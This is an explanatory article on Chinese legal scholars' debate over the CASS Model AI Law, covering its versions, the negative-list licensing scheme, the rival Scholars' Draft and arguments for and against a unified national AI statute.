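# The debate among Chinese legal scholars over the CASS Model AI Law

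## What the Model AI Law is and who is arguing about it

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is an unofficial draft of a national AI statute for China. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), heads the team that wrote it. The team released its first version in August 2023 and reached version 3.0 in 2025. No version has legal force, and as of early November 2026 China had no national AI statute. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

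Chinese legal scholars have had no official text of an AI law to discuss, so they have debated one another's drafts. The Model AI Law was the first of these. It would cover all of AI in one statute, require a permit for activities on an official list and simple registration for most others, and put one national authority in charge. Each of these choices has critics, and some scholars doubt that China should write such a law at all.

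### What an expert draft is for

CASS is China's national academy for the social sciences and answers to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Its researchers work for the state but do not make law, and the texts they publish do not bind any ministry. Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023) called the first version of the Model AI Law a hypothetical draft.

An expert draft (专家建议稿) is a complete bill, with numbered articles, definitions and penalties, that scholars propose to the legislature. When the government announces plans for a law, as the State Council did for AI in 2023, one or more groups of scholars may write one. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum run by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains that some drafts feed directly into the official bill, while others make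 no progress for years. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team of scholars to work on a personal information law, and the team, as the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua later recounted, produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled until the government resumed it in the late 2010s. By then technology and law had changed, and little of the 2005 text is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

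*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the same statute as proof that experts have substantially shaped Chinese lawmaking, and cites an interview with the same Zhou Hanhua. Both accounts can be right, because scholars can contribute to a law over fifteen years even if hardly any of their wording survives. The statute therefore offers only modest encouragement to anyone who hopes to see the Model AI Law enacted.

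The draft could still influence legislation. Its drafters explicitly offered version 1.0 as a reference for legislative work. MLex reported in *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) that the experts behind version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation. An official bill, if one comes, will also have to settle questions about permits, authority and liability for which the scholars have already drafted articles.

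### The existing rules and the basic terms

Wang and colleagues describe four tiers of Chinese law, from highest to lowest: statutes from the national legislature, the State Council's administrative regulations, departmental rules and local regulations, and lesser official documents. The main AI-specific rules are on the third tier. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued one set for recommendation algorithms, one for deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media) and, jointly with six other government bodies, one for generative AI. The generative AI rules took effect on 15 August 2023, the same day version 1.0 of the Model AI Law appeared. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes an abrupt turn from the regulator's control-heavy draft in April to a milder final text in July that gave more weight to innovation. As a statute, the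 Model AI Law would rank above all three sets of rules.

Writing short rules for one technology or problem at a time is called small-incision legislation. China's internet regulator was still doing this in December 2025, when it proposed rules for AI that behaves like a human. Users would see a reminder at login and every two hours that they are dealing with a machine (Bloomberg Law, *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems*, 2025). The alternative is a unified AI law, one national statute for AI as a whole.

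Licensing means that a company needs the government's permission before it starts an activity. Filing means that it registers the activity and the authority supervises it afterwards. The Model AI Law uses licensing for whatever is on its "negative list" and filing for everything else. Under the filing rules in Article 44 of version 1.0, a provider would submit its contact details, the product's field of use, the types of algorithm in it and a safety self-assessment within ten working days after launch. China already runs filing systems for algorithms and generative AI, which McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) write in *Regulating AI in China* are meant to let regulators see which services are in use and step in where necessary. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 2,579 entries in these registers by August 2024.

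Risk grading is a different technique, in which the legislator sorts AI systems by risk and attaches duties to each level. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain practices, sets specific requirements for high-risk systems and applies transparency rules to some others. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University of China, translated the full Act into Chinese as *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024).

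### The plan of the draft

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a full English translation of version 1.0, organised by the research group Concordia AI. The model law has 73 articles in seven chapters. The first six chapters contain the substantive provisions, and the short seventh contains definitions and the starting date.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents in version 1.0 |
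|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles | 1–14 | Human control, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness; a National AI Office as the responsible authority; limits on content |
| 2. Support for development | 15–22 | Public computing power, shared data, training of specialists, funding, trial use of AI by state agencies |
| 3. Management system | 23–32 | The negative list and its permits |
| 4. Duties of developers and providers | 33–50 | Security tests before release, incident reports, explanations to users, an audit at least every two years |
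| 5. Governance bodies | 51–60 | Powers of the national authority, national security review, supervised trials, countermeasures against foreign restrictions |
| 6. Liability | 61–70 | Fines, damages, leniency for companies that put their compliance in order |

Under the Model AI Law, fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Companies that build foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks, would have to set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish an annual social responsibility report. The law would also apply to activities abroad that affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations in China.

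The draft assigns duties to developers and providers and defines users as a third role. A provider offers AI, or technical support for it, commercially or to the public. A user uses AI in line with its nature and purpose. The Chinese text defines developers more narrowly than the English suggests, as those who engage *only* in research and development, such as designing algorithms or training models. On a literal reading, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it is a provider and not a developer. This makes it unclear whether the special duties of foundation model developers would bind the companies most likely to have such models.

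### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Wang and colleagues date version 1.0 to 15 August 2023, but Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)* gives 16 August. The draft came out of a CASS research project on how China reviews and regulates the ethics of AI. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September. Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a law firm's notice, describes it as an update of the August text that deals with safety and the distribution of responsibilities, and says further revisions will follow.

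The next revision was larger. The team published *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) on 16 April 2024, at a conference that CASS hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities, among them Tsinghua and Tongji. By then the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex. The changes went in more than one direction:

- An expert committee on AI ethics joined the national authority, and state bodies and platform operators received duties of their own.
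- Tax credits would reward developers and providers for spending on safety.
- The filing duty shrank. Version 1.0 had imposed it on every provider outside the negative list; version 2.0 exempted those with few users.
- New rules on intellectual property dealt with the use of training data and with the protection of what AI produces, additions that Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) put in its headline.
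- People who offer AI free of charge and as open source could have their liability reduced or waived under certain conditions.

The open-source provisions address an objection that the analyst Qiheng Chen raised in the DigiChina forum of August 2023. Chen objected that the draft treated open-source models like any others, even though their developers may lack the means to meet ongoing compliance requirements. Wang and colleagues describe the whole revision as a turn towards incentives for innovation. The tax credits and the narrower filing duty fit that description, but the ethics committee and the new duties for platforms add supervision.

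Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's research society for network and information law. Yang Xingfang (2025), in *智能向善的新解法*, reported for the newspaper Legal Daily that it builds ethical governance into the whole life cycle of a technology and adds a mechanism for assessing and adjusting policy as AI changes. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) drew attention to a clearer fair-use rule for training open-source foundation models and a stronger "safe harbour", which shields providers of generative AI from liability for infringement if they meet set conditions. The proposal also makes recommendations on AI in medicine and finance. The multilingual edition followed in June. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary of it by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists further additions: support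 for small and medium-sized companies, protection for whistleblowers and clauses on the rights of end users. Version 3.0 keeps the permit-and-filing system based on a negative list, which had drawn comment from the start.

### Who is taking part

The June 2025 edition names 30 creators, with Zhou Hui first. They include the academics Zhu Yue of Tongji University and Di Xingsi of Guangzhou University, but also Zhu Lingfeng, the data protection officer of the company Dreamsmart Group, and Wang Xiang of the State Information Center, a government research body.

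A second group published a rival bill on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0. Its Chinese title, 人工智能法（学者建议稿）, marks it as a proposal from scholars, and it is usually called the Scholars' Draft in English. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had seven drafters. Zhang Linghan teaches at China University of Political Science and Law and was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to Global Times. Yang Jianjun is at Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben are also university law scholars. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

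Their bill also proposes a unified AI law with a chapter on promoting development, but it gives users' rights a separate chapter and uses a different central category, "critical AI" (关键人工智能). This covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have additional duties, but they would file rather than apply for a permit.

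The sceptics of a unified law are a looser group. They include Ding Xiaodong, who translated the EU Act, and a commentator on a Fudan University site who warns against rushing to legislate while the technology is moving so quickly. Researchers with government ties do not form their own camp, since Cheng Ying worked on one bill and Wang Xiang on the other.

Several of these people contributed to a symposium on the necessity and feasibility of an AI law, which the social sciences journal of Beihang University in Beijing published in May 2024. Its seven short essays (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *人工智能法*) cover the aims of such a law, its scope, its structure and its relation to existing legislation. Zhou Hui presents version 2.0 of the Model Law, and Zhang Linghan presents the Scholars' Draft. The editors write in their introduction that faster AI legislation has become the mainstream view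 among academics, even if its goals and specific rules remain in dispute. The list of contributors is poor evidence that this view is mainstream, because nearly all of them had already put their names to a bill. Six of the eight had co-written the Scholars' Draft, and a seventh was Zhou Hui.

The same caution applies to defences of the Model AI Law elsewhere. The Wang paper calls the draft's approach "measured", but at least four of its five authors appear among the creators of version 3.0. They know the text well, and their account of its contents is useful, but their praise is not independent.

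Many critics write about AI legislation in general and never mention the draft. In an essay in the Beihang symposium, for example, Han Xuzhi argues that an AI law should exempt pure scientific research and regulate only development that leads to a product or service, since university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments. The objection applies to Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, which covers "research and development" without any such exception. But Han's essay doesn't name the Model AI Law, and it cites Hou Dongde as the scholar who holds the opposite view.

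## Whether China needs a single AI law

China has so far governed AI through separate, narrow rules, an approach known as small-incision legislation. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, traces each set of rules to the problem that prompted it. Worries about information bubbles and manipulated opinion led to the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Convincing fake images and video led to the deep synthesis rules later that year, which required providers to label synthetic content. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023. In 2025 regulators set out the labelling duty in separate measures with national standards. In 2026 they issued interim measures on virtual companions and other AI that imitates human company, because users may become emotionally dependent on it.

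Evidence on how well such rules work is thin. The labelling measures require a visible label and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) cites a survey by an unnamed university team, which found that users' scepticism towards content of unknown origin rose by almost 40% after the measures took effect. When the team helped trace one case of fake news, the hidden marks cut the search from the usual 72 hours to 12. The newspaper also reports that many AI-made videos and livestreams still carry no label.

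### The case for one statute

Zhou Hui, who leads the drafting team, argued for a statute in the Beihang symposium of May 2024. He said the existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and require. He argued that a statute could set legal boundaries for developing, offering and using AI, and add special provisions for high-risk AI and foundation models.

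Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new permit by departmental rule, so the Model AI Law's negative list would need at least a State Council regulation. Zhou gives no example of the limited coverage, but Han Xuzhi notes in the same symposium that the internet regulator's rules can cover only AI services, which leaves out products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots.

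The lawyer Zeng Lin gives another example in Procuratorate Daily. The generative AI rules prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property when training models. Because these are only departmental rules, a court can use them to decide how much care a company owed, but not as the direct legal basis for finding an infringement.

The legislature could fix both weaknesses without a unified AI law. Zeng wants it to amend the Copyright Law and wants the courts to publish interpretations and guiding cases. In October 2025 the legislature took a similar route by adding AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, which already has the rank of a statute. Zhou's point about rank was therefore stronger in 2024 than it is now.

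Wang Yi, who also works at the CASS Institute of Law, relies less on legal rank in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang objects that China's AI provisions are scattered across many laws and have no common purpose. As a result, no rule covers some matters, while authorities supervise others twice. Separate rules also tend to define the same terms differently or contradict one another.

Wang does not name two rules that conflict. Cheng Ying comes closer in an essay in the Beihang symposium, writing that companies commonly say they cannot tell how the evaluation of large models relates to the ethics review of science and technology, and that the two partly duplicate each other.

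Wang's remedy is a single statute whose declared purpose is to build trust in AI. Most scholars, Wang writes, treat AI law as a matter of weighing efficiency, safety and innovation against one another. Wang believes that trust would serve all three:

- People who expect redress when an algorithm wrongs them will use AI more readily.
- Companies that expect stable rules will spend less on protecting themselves and more on research.
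- Regulators who trust companies have less reason to demand strict approval in advance.

The statute would contain only minimum rules, such as bans on algorithmic discrimination and data abuse, a basic duty to explain decisions, and a way to trace responsibility. Regulators would write and update the details. Wang cites a 2025 article by Zhou Hui for this arrangement.

However, a legislator who wants patients to trust medical AI must still decide how much explanation to require from its maker, and every extra requirement burdens the maker. Wang also describes trustworthy AI as the central aim of the EU's AI Act, and reports the criticism that the Act makes innovation harder for small companies. The article's argument about gaps and overlaps is stronger. It supports a unified law in general rather than the Model AI Law, which Wang does not discuss.

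### The case for waiting

Some of the drafters' colleagues at the Institute of Law disagree with them. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow there, set out the case for sectoral rules first in an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). In Zhi's view, China should continue with rules for separate fields and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering all of them could dissolve into vague principles. Court cases, local legislation and experimental rules would meanwhile supply experience for a national statute. (China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) prints English excerpts in which Zhi's answers run together with those of a second interviewee, Dai Xin, so only the Chinese text shows who holds which view.)

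Zhi argues that the time is right for an AI law only if legislators meet three conditions. They must understand the inherent patterns of AI's development. They must know how industry uses AI, because otherwise they cannot decide what to regulate or how strictly. They must also have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators enforce them.

These tests have no threshold, and Zhi does not say who would apply them. China may already be close to passing the test on existing rules, since Zhi describes a multi-level body of AI law and initial risk controls for AI's whole life cycle. China may never pass the test on AI's development while the technology keeps changing. A government could therefore use the same tests to justify a law next year or an indefinite delay.

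Zhi nevertheless opposes only an early unified law, and partly agrees with Zhou Hui about the legal rank of the rules. Zhi's list of tasks for the next three to five years includes moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level, but does not include a comprehensive statute.

The two also differ less than they seem to over local experiments. Both support them, but Zhi wants them to come before the statute, whereas Zhou wants the statute to authorise them. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as scouting the way for later rules on AI safety, much as Zhi recommends. Version 2.0 of the Model AI Law provides for experiments in "AI special zones", whose host cities would have more freedom to regulate.

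Zhou Hanhua (2024), in *论我国人工智能立法的定位*, goes further than Zhi, who is from the same institute. Part of China's AI legislation treats AI as a problem of managing online content, which Zhou Hanhua thinks is a poor fit for a frontier technology and industry. Zhou Hanhua would instead enact, amend, repeal and reinterpret provisions in the separate branches of law, in small, fast steps, and warns that a "one-size-fits-all" statute could do damage that would be hard to undo. In Procuratorate Daily, Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University recommends a similar method of repeatedly finding a problem, amending the relevant law and watching the result. Of all the sceptics, these two come closest to opposing a unified law at any date, because their method leaves little role for one.

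Yao Xu, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that a comprehensive law is "by no means the best path". Yao's main evidence comes from the EU. Many countries modelled their privacy laws on its General Data Protection Regulation, but by the time those laws took effect, the EU had begun to doubt parts of the regulation. Yao expects the EU's AI Act to be extremely difficult to adjust too.

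Later events only partly support this. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU had evidently set deadlines it could not meet, but it was able to change them a little over two years after passing the Act.

Yao would rather adjust China's existing rules. For example, nearly 800 models have completed filing under the generative AI rules, and Yao thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing procedure needs reform. Yao says regulation can help innovation by making clear what companies may do, and that laws on new things usually meet little resistance after ten years or so, once people understand the problems. The objection is therefore to passing a comprehensive law early. Neither Yao nor Zhi mentions the Model AI Law.

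Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, also says that the time is not fully right for a unified AI law, but on grounds of legal theory. Mei argues that a unified law for a new field needs its own subject matter and methods, and proposes to build these around deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. Mei thinks that legislators have not yet changed their thinking enough.

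Ding Xiaodong objects more to uniform rules than to the number of statutes. In *人工智能风险的法律规制*, Ding (2024) criticises the EU for trying to regulate every AI risk uniformly, and calls its risk levels unscientific and rigid. Ding argues that China should instead regulate by context, according to each industry and its existing legal relationships. Regulation would focus mainly on those who apply AI or on products that contain it. Companies that supply AI systems would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. Ding would also treat public authorities differently from businesses, and let injured people sue businesses.

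A single statute could contain all of this, so Ding's argument does not rule one out. Ding is criticizing the EU Act, but the argument also counts against the Model AI Law's chapter of general duties for developers and providers.

### A statute that leaves matters open

Other scholars accept a national AI law but would keep it general. Zheng Zhifeng, a co-author of the Scholars' Draft, argues in the Beihang symposium that legislators should write down what experience has settled and deliberately leave the rest to later laws. He points out that even China's Civil Code leaves a great deal out, though lawyers have had far longer to work on its subjects. In his view, the AI law could record shared ethical principles and useful lessons from local rules, but should leave property rights in data to later data legislation because scholars have not agreed on them. Clauses that apply except "where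 other laws provide otherwise" would connect the statute to these later laws.

It is not obvious what a general AI law should leave out. The Scholars' Draft has provisions on nine uses of AI, including medical AI and self-driving cars. Zheng defends these provisions as guidance for later laws, but Cheng Ying, who helped write the draft, recommends in the symposium that sectoral laws deal with road-test permits and liability for medical AI.

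Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University Law School, told Legal Daily that legislation should focus on a two-layer framework. One layer would direct everyone in the AI industry to the social values and interests that matter most. The other would determine which body decides which questions, and by what procedure. Dai does not object to passing such a law soon. By this standard, the Model AI Law contains too much. Its principles and its provisions on a national AI authority would fit, but the filing deadline and regular audits in version 1.0 would not.

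Zhou Hui is closer to this camp than the length of the draft suggests. In the symposium, Zhou writes that where no conclusion is possible yet, the law should indicate a direction and leave room for later additions. Zhou disagrees with Zheng and Dai about how many questions can be answered now.

Several proposals pair a general statute with more flexible rules:

- Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, would have the statute create abstract rights and duties. Regulators would then adjust the details through sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.
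- Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024), in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开*, want a basic law with two branches, one for promoting the industry and one for technical standards.
- Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, favour general provisions followed by specific ones.

Zhang Linghan, who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, a complete bill, still seems open to a more comprehensive AI law. In an article two years after the draft, Zhang wrote that the interim rules of 2023 leave room for such a law and that China is moving towards a higher-level legal framework. But Zhang also wrote that effective governance "may depend less on a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge.

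Zhang's earlier position was also more gradual than a full bill suggests. *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) called for a statute in the style of general provisions, which legislators would improve step by step. That article recommends what China should enact. The 2026 article is written for an international readership and explains what China has done. Zhang's emphasis has shifted, but Zhang has not opposed a statute.

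### What the government has announced

The State Council's 2023 plan, which Zheng quotes in the symposium, included preparing a draft AI law to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2024 plan repeated the item. Hu and Hong prematurely took the 2023 entry as a reason to move from asking whether China should legislate to asking how. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed a draft AI law, although the legislature's own plan for that year still mentioned AI legislation.

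Officials took the subject up again in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said research on AI legislation would speed up that year. In April MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) highlighted an article in which Wang Hongyu, an official in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, combined new priorities with earlier policy thinking.

Both annual plans came out on 11 May, and Legal Daily quotes them. The State Council called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. It also wanted laws on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses. The Standing Committee more cautiously told the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review depending on circumstances.

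Procuratorate Daily reads the two plans as a steady move from sectoral rules to comprehensive legislation. Zhi also cites the plans as evidence of progress but still recommends starting with sectoral rules. The State Council calls for sectoral rules and comprehensive legislation at the same time, so its text allows both readings.

On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said work on an AI law would speed up. The headline of IT之家's report, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), writes "AI Law" as the title of a statute. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, spoke of "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). That legislation would provide the main structure of China's AI law, with separate legislation on shared elements and important uses.

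A statute like the Model AI Law would fit that description, but so would Dai's framework or Hu and Hong's basic law with branches. The promise of separate laws rules out a single all-embracing code, which Yao warns against and Zhou Hui does not propose. Zhou had used the phrase "comprehensive legislation" in the title of a 2025 article, but the phrase is common, and there is no evidence that any scholar's argument caused the official changes. Caixin's report gives no date for an official draft.

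## The negative list: licensing, innovation and the definition of risk

Any comprehensive AI law would have to settle which activities need the government's permission. The Model AI Law leaves this to a negative list, which it does not include. It only sets out who writes the list and what a company must do if its product is on it. China's existing negative lists, for market access and foreign investment, name industries and activities, which are easier to identify than risks.

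### How the permit works

Under Article 23 of version 1.0, in DigiChina's translation, the national AI authority leads the drafting of the negative list and updates it periodically. It considers how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much national security, the public interest, the economic order, or the rights of people and organisations would be harmed if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, illegally obtained or illegally used it.

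The test for harm is narrow because it concerns AI that someone has attacked or misused, so a medical system that gives wrong diagnoses without any interference does not clearly meet it. The rival Scholars' Draft grades AI by almost the same two criteria but leaves out the condition about attack or misuse, so its test also covers AI that causes harm in normal use.

A company needs a permit before it researches, develops or provides anything on the list. The main conditions are:

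- The applicant is a legal person established in mainland China, and a Chinese citizen is in charge.
- It employs specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance.
- It has systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, as well as technical safeguards and an emergency plan.
- It has suitable premises, equipment and funds.

The authority has 10 working days for a preliminary review and must decide within 45 days of accepting the application. It can extend the deadline by 10 days, so a company with complete papers should wait no more than 55 days. The authority must give written reasons for a refusal. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline.

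Some of the documents required for a permit make little sense for research. Applicants must submit a safety assessment and a summary of the logs from their technical safeguards. A developer that needs a permit before starting work is unlikely to have either, because the system does not exist yet.

Permits are limited in time and scope. If a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk, the holder must apply again. The draft does not set a minimum size for such a change, so a company that updates its model every few months could be applying almost continuously.

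A company that operates without a permit would have to stop and could face a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. The fine would be zero for a start-up with no revenue. The authority must publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect and publish revisions promptly, but the draft gives companies no transition period when their existing products are added to the list.

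Providers of AI that is not on the negative list can launch without prior approval and file afterwards. The authority then has 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number. These providers must still meet the draft's general duties, such as managing risks and storing the records for at least three years.

### What changed after version 1.0

Zhou Hui described the arrangement in version 2.0 in the Beihang symposium of May 2024. The main change concerned small providers.

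| Activity | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or providing listed AI | Permit first | Permit first |
| Providing unlisted AI to many users | Filing after launch | Filing after launch |
| Providing unlisted AI to few users | Filing after launch | No filing |
| Only developing unlisted AI | No filing | No filing |

Suppose the authority put AI that controls power grids on the list. Three firms would then face different rules under version 2.0:

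- Firm A wants to develop a model for controlling a power grid. It needs a permit before development begins, even if another company will operate the model.
- Firm B offers a homework app that is not on the list and has more users than the threshold. It can launch without permission but must file.
- Firm C offers a similar app to a few hundred pupils, which in this example is below the threshold. It needs neither a permit nor a filing, though it still has general duties such as fairness and explainability.

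Firm C would presumably have to file once it passed the user threshold, but Zhou does not say what the threshold is or how to count users. The number of users is also a poor measure of harm. A diagnostic tool used by only fifty doctors may still affect thousands of patients. Unless the authority listed such tools, the developer might not have to file, even though the developer of a popular photo filter would.

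Version 3.0 keeps this system. Zhou and colleagues write that its policy assessments would cover both new and existing legal instruments. If those assessments covered the negative list, the authority would have a regular opportunity to remove outdated entries.

### Zhou Hui's defence of the list

Zhou prefers a list to general risk grading because AI changes quickly. If the standards for each grade were unclear, companies could not plan their business and would spend more on compliance. A list would require prior approval only for the key risks, and the authority would supervise other large services after launch. Wang Jun, another drafter, sees a commercial benefit in clear duties. Johanna Costigan reports in the DigiChina forum that Wang thinks consumers' distrust is limiting the industry's growth.

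China's experience with grading gives Zhou some support. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, who do not discuss the Model AI Law, observe that the existing rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI provide for grading but describe it only roughly. They argue that the lack of standards has turned the grading of algorithms into a formality.

However, a list gives companies certainty only if its entries are precise. Most companies could tell whether an entry for "self-driving software on public roads" covered them, but an entry for "AI with a major effect on society" would leave them as unsure as an unclear risk grade would.

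Two contributors to the DigiChina forum raised this problem when version 1.0 came out. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what was on the list, and that it was unclear how the list related to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back the technology, and said the draft lacked details or criteria. Article 23 does contain criteria, but almost any important AI system could meet them, so they do little to address Shi's concern.

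The negative list therefore still depends on a judgement about what counts as risky. The national AI authority makes that judgement, and Article 23 does not require it to consult companies or explain its entries. A negative list would also work as a sanctions list under another article, which lets the authority list foreign organisations if their AI activities harm China's security or public interests, or the rights of its citizens.

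The EU AI Act relies on lists more than Zhou's contrast with risk grading suggests. The highest of its four risk levels is a list of bans. Xu and Zhang describe bans on systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or give them social scores, along with restrictions on live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, data and technical documentation. An annex to the Act names many of the high-risk uses, so this level is partly a list too. But the EU's legislators wrote that list into the law, and most providers of the systems in the annex check their own compliance without applying for a government permit. The Model AI Law would be stricter than the EU Act for listed AI, though version 1.0 has no list of banned applications, as Hunter Dorwart noted in the DigiChina forum.

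*家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (Ling Bin and Ma Runyi, 2025) describes the EU's approach as "paternalistic" control and finds a "companion" style of regulation in China and the UK. But the Model Law's negative-list permit, which companies need even for research, fits the "paternalistic" description better.

### Permits at the research stage

Han Xuzhi argues for exempting pure research from regulation. Han does not name the Model AI Law, but the argument would apply especially to these permits. In the Beihang symposium, Han points out that the Chinese word for R&D (研发) combines research with development, which Han would treat separately. Han still wants the law to cover the whole chain from developer to user, and criticises the EU's focus on AI that companies put on the market or into use.

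Chinese regulators have already made a similar distinction. The internet regulator's draft rules on generative AI covered development, as Kawashima notes, but the final rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would bring research back under control for AI on the negative list.

A blanket exemption for research would have its own problems. A laboratory may train a model for research and sell access to it a year later, and some dangers arise without any product, for example if someone steals a powerful model from a university. Requiring permits only for a few dangerous kinds of research would address these problems with less burden than requiring them for everything on a long list.

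The permit conditions would also bar individuals from developing listed AI on their own. The draft's definition of a developer includes individuals, but only legal persons can apply for a permit.

Comparing the two bills' licensing rules, Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and credit the Scholars' Draft with removing "restrictive entry barriers". Most of them also worked on version 3.0, yet they present the rival bill as easier on new companies. They exaggerate the difference when they contrast the Scholars' Draft with pre-approval for "all AI technologies", because the Model AI Law requires approval only for what is on its negative list.

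None of these writers has data on what permits would cost. Zhou, Han and the Wang paper all base their arguments on how companies and laboratories would probably respond. Cheng Ying, a co-author of the Scholars' Draft, comes closer to evidence in the symposium, citing research that found small and medium-sized AI companies generally knew little about the current rules. Cheng infers that identical duties could give large companies an advantage, but reports no sample size or percentages, and the finding concerns existing rules.

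China's filing registers cannot settle the question either. Their thousands of entries show that many companies manage to file, but the registers do not record how many products were delayed or never released. They also cannot show the effect of a permit, which a company must wait for before it can start.

### Critical AI and the case for security

The Scholars' Draft would require a licence only where another law or administrative regulation does. Its additional duties would apply to critical AI, meaning AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people, and large foundation models. Zhang and colleagues would measure a model's size by its computing power, number of parameters and scale of use. Other laws and regulations could add types of critical AI. The state would identify critical AI, and a provider would have to register within seven working days of being notified.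 The provider would also need a security management unit, a named person in charge of protection and an emergency plan, and would have to carry out a risk assessment at least once a year.

The authorities would adjust the grades as technology, industries and uses change. Zhang Linghan argues in the symposium that this avoids treating all AI alike and eases the burden on ordinary developers. Zhang also quotes the premier, Li Qiang, as saying that not developing is the greatest insecurity.

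Under the Scholars' Draft, the authorities would still have to decide what counts as a "significant" impact and how large a foundation model must be, so they would have much the same discretion as under the Model AI Law. But wrongly putting a harmless product on the Model AI Law's negative list would delay its launch, whereas wrongly classing it as critical under the Scholars' Draft would give the provider extra work without stopping sales.

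A permit works better for a dangerous product, because the authority can stop the product before anyone uses it. Under the Scholars' Draft, the notice might arrive after the product had caused harm. Zhou's worry about business planning also applies to the draft, since a provider might not know its product was critical until the notice came.

Yang Jianjun, another co-author of the Scholars' Draft, makes the case for security in the same symposium. Yang argues that AI failures can spread from a company to its users, society and the state, so the country should first guard against attacks, interference, illegal use and accidents, and develop AI on that basis. Yang's idea of security also includes reliability, transparency, fairness and privacy. Developers of critical AI would have to plan and build safeguards alongside the system. Yang also wants the law to prevent social scoring and the monitoring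 of people's emotions at work or in education.

As evidence, Yang cites legal limits on facial recognition in Britain and France, and IBM's decision in 2020 to stop offering general facial recognition software. These examples show that others have been cautious, but not how much harm their caution prevented or how much innovation it held back. Yang also warns that excessively strict control could stifle the technology, and the bill Yang helped write has no general permit system. Yang's position suggests that a scholar can give priority to security without supporting the negative list.

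### Risk that depends on the use

Xu and Zhang fear "over-securitisation", in which a government treats so much of a technology as a security problem that companies stop experimenting. They think the EU can accept strict rules because it lags in AI and mainly wants to protect its citizens from foreign suppliers. China is trying to catch up with the United States, so Xu and Zhang would put more weight on development while keeping a minimum level of safety.

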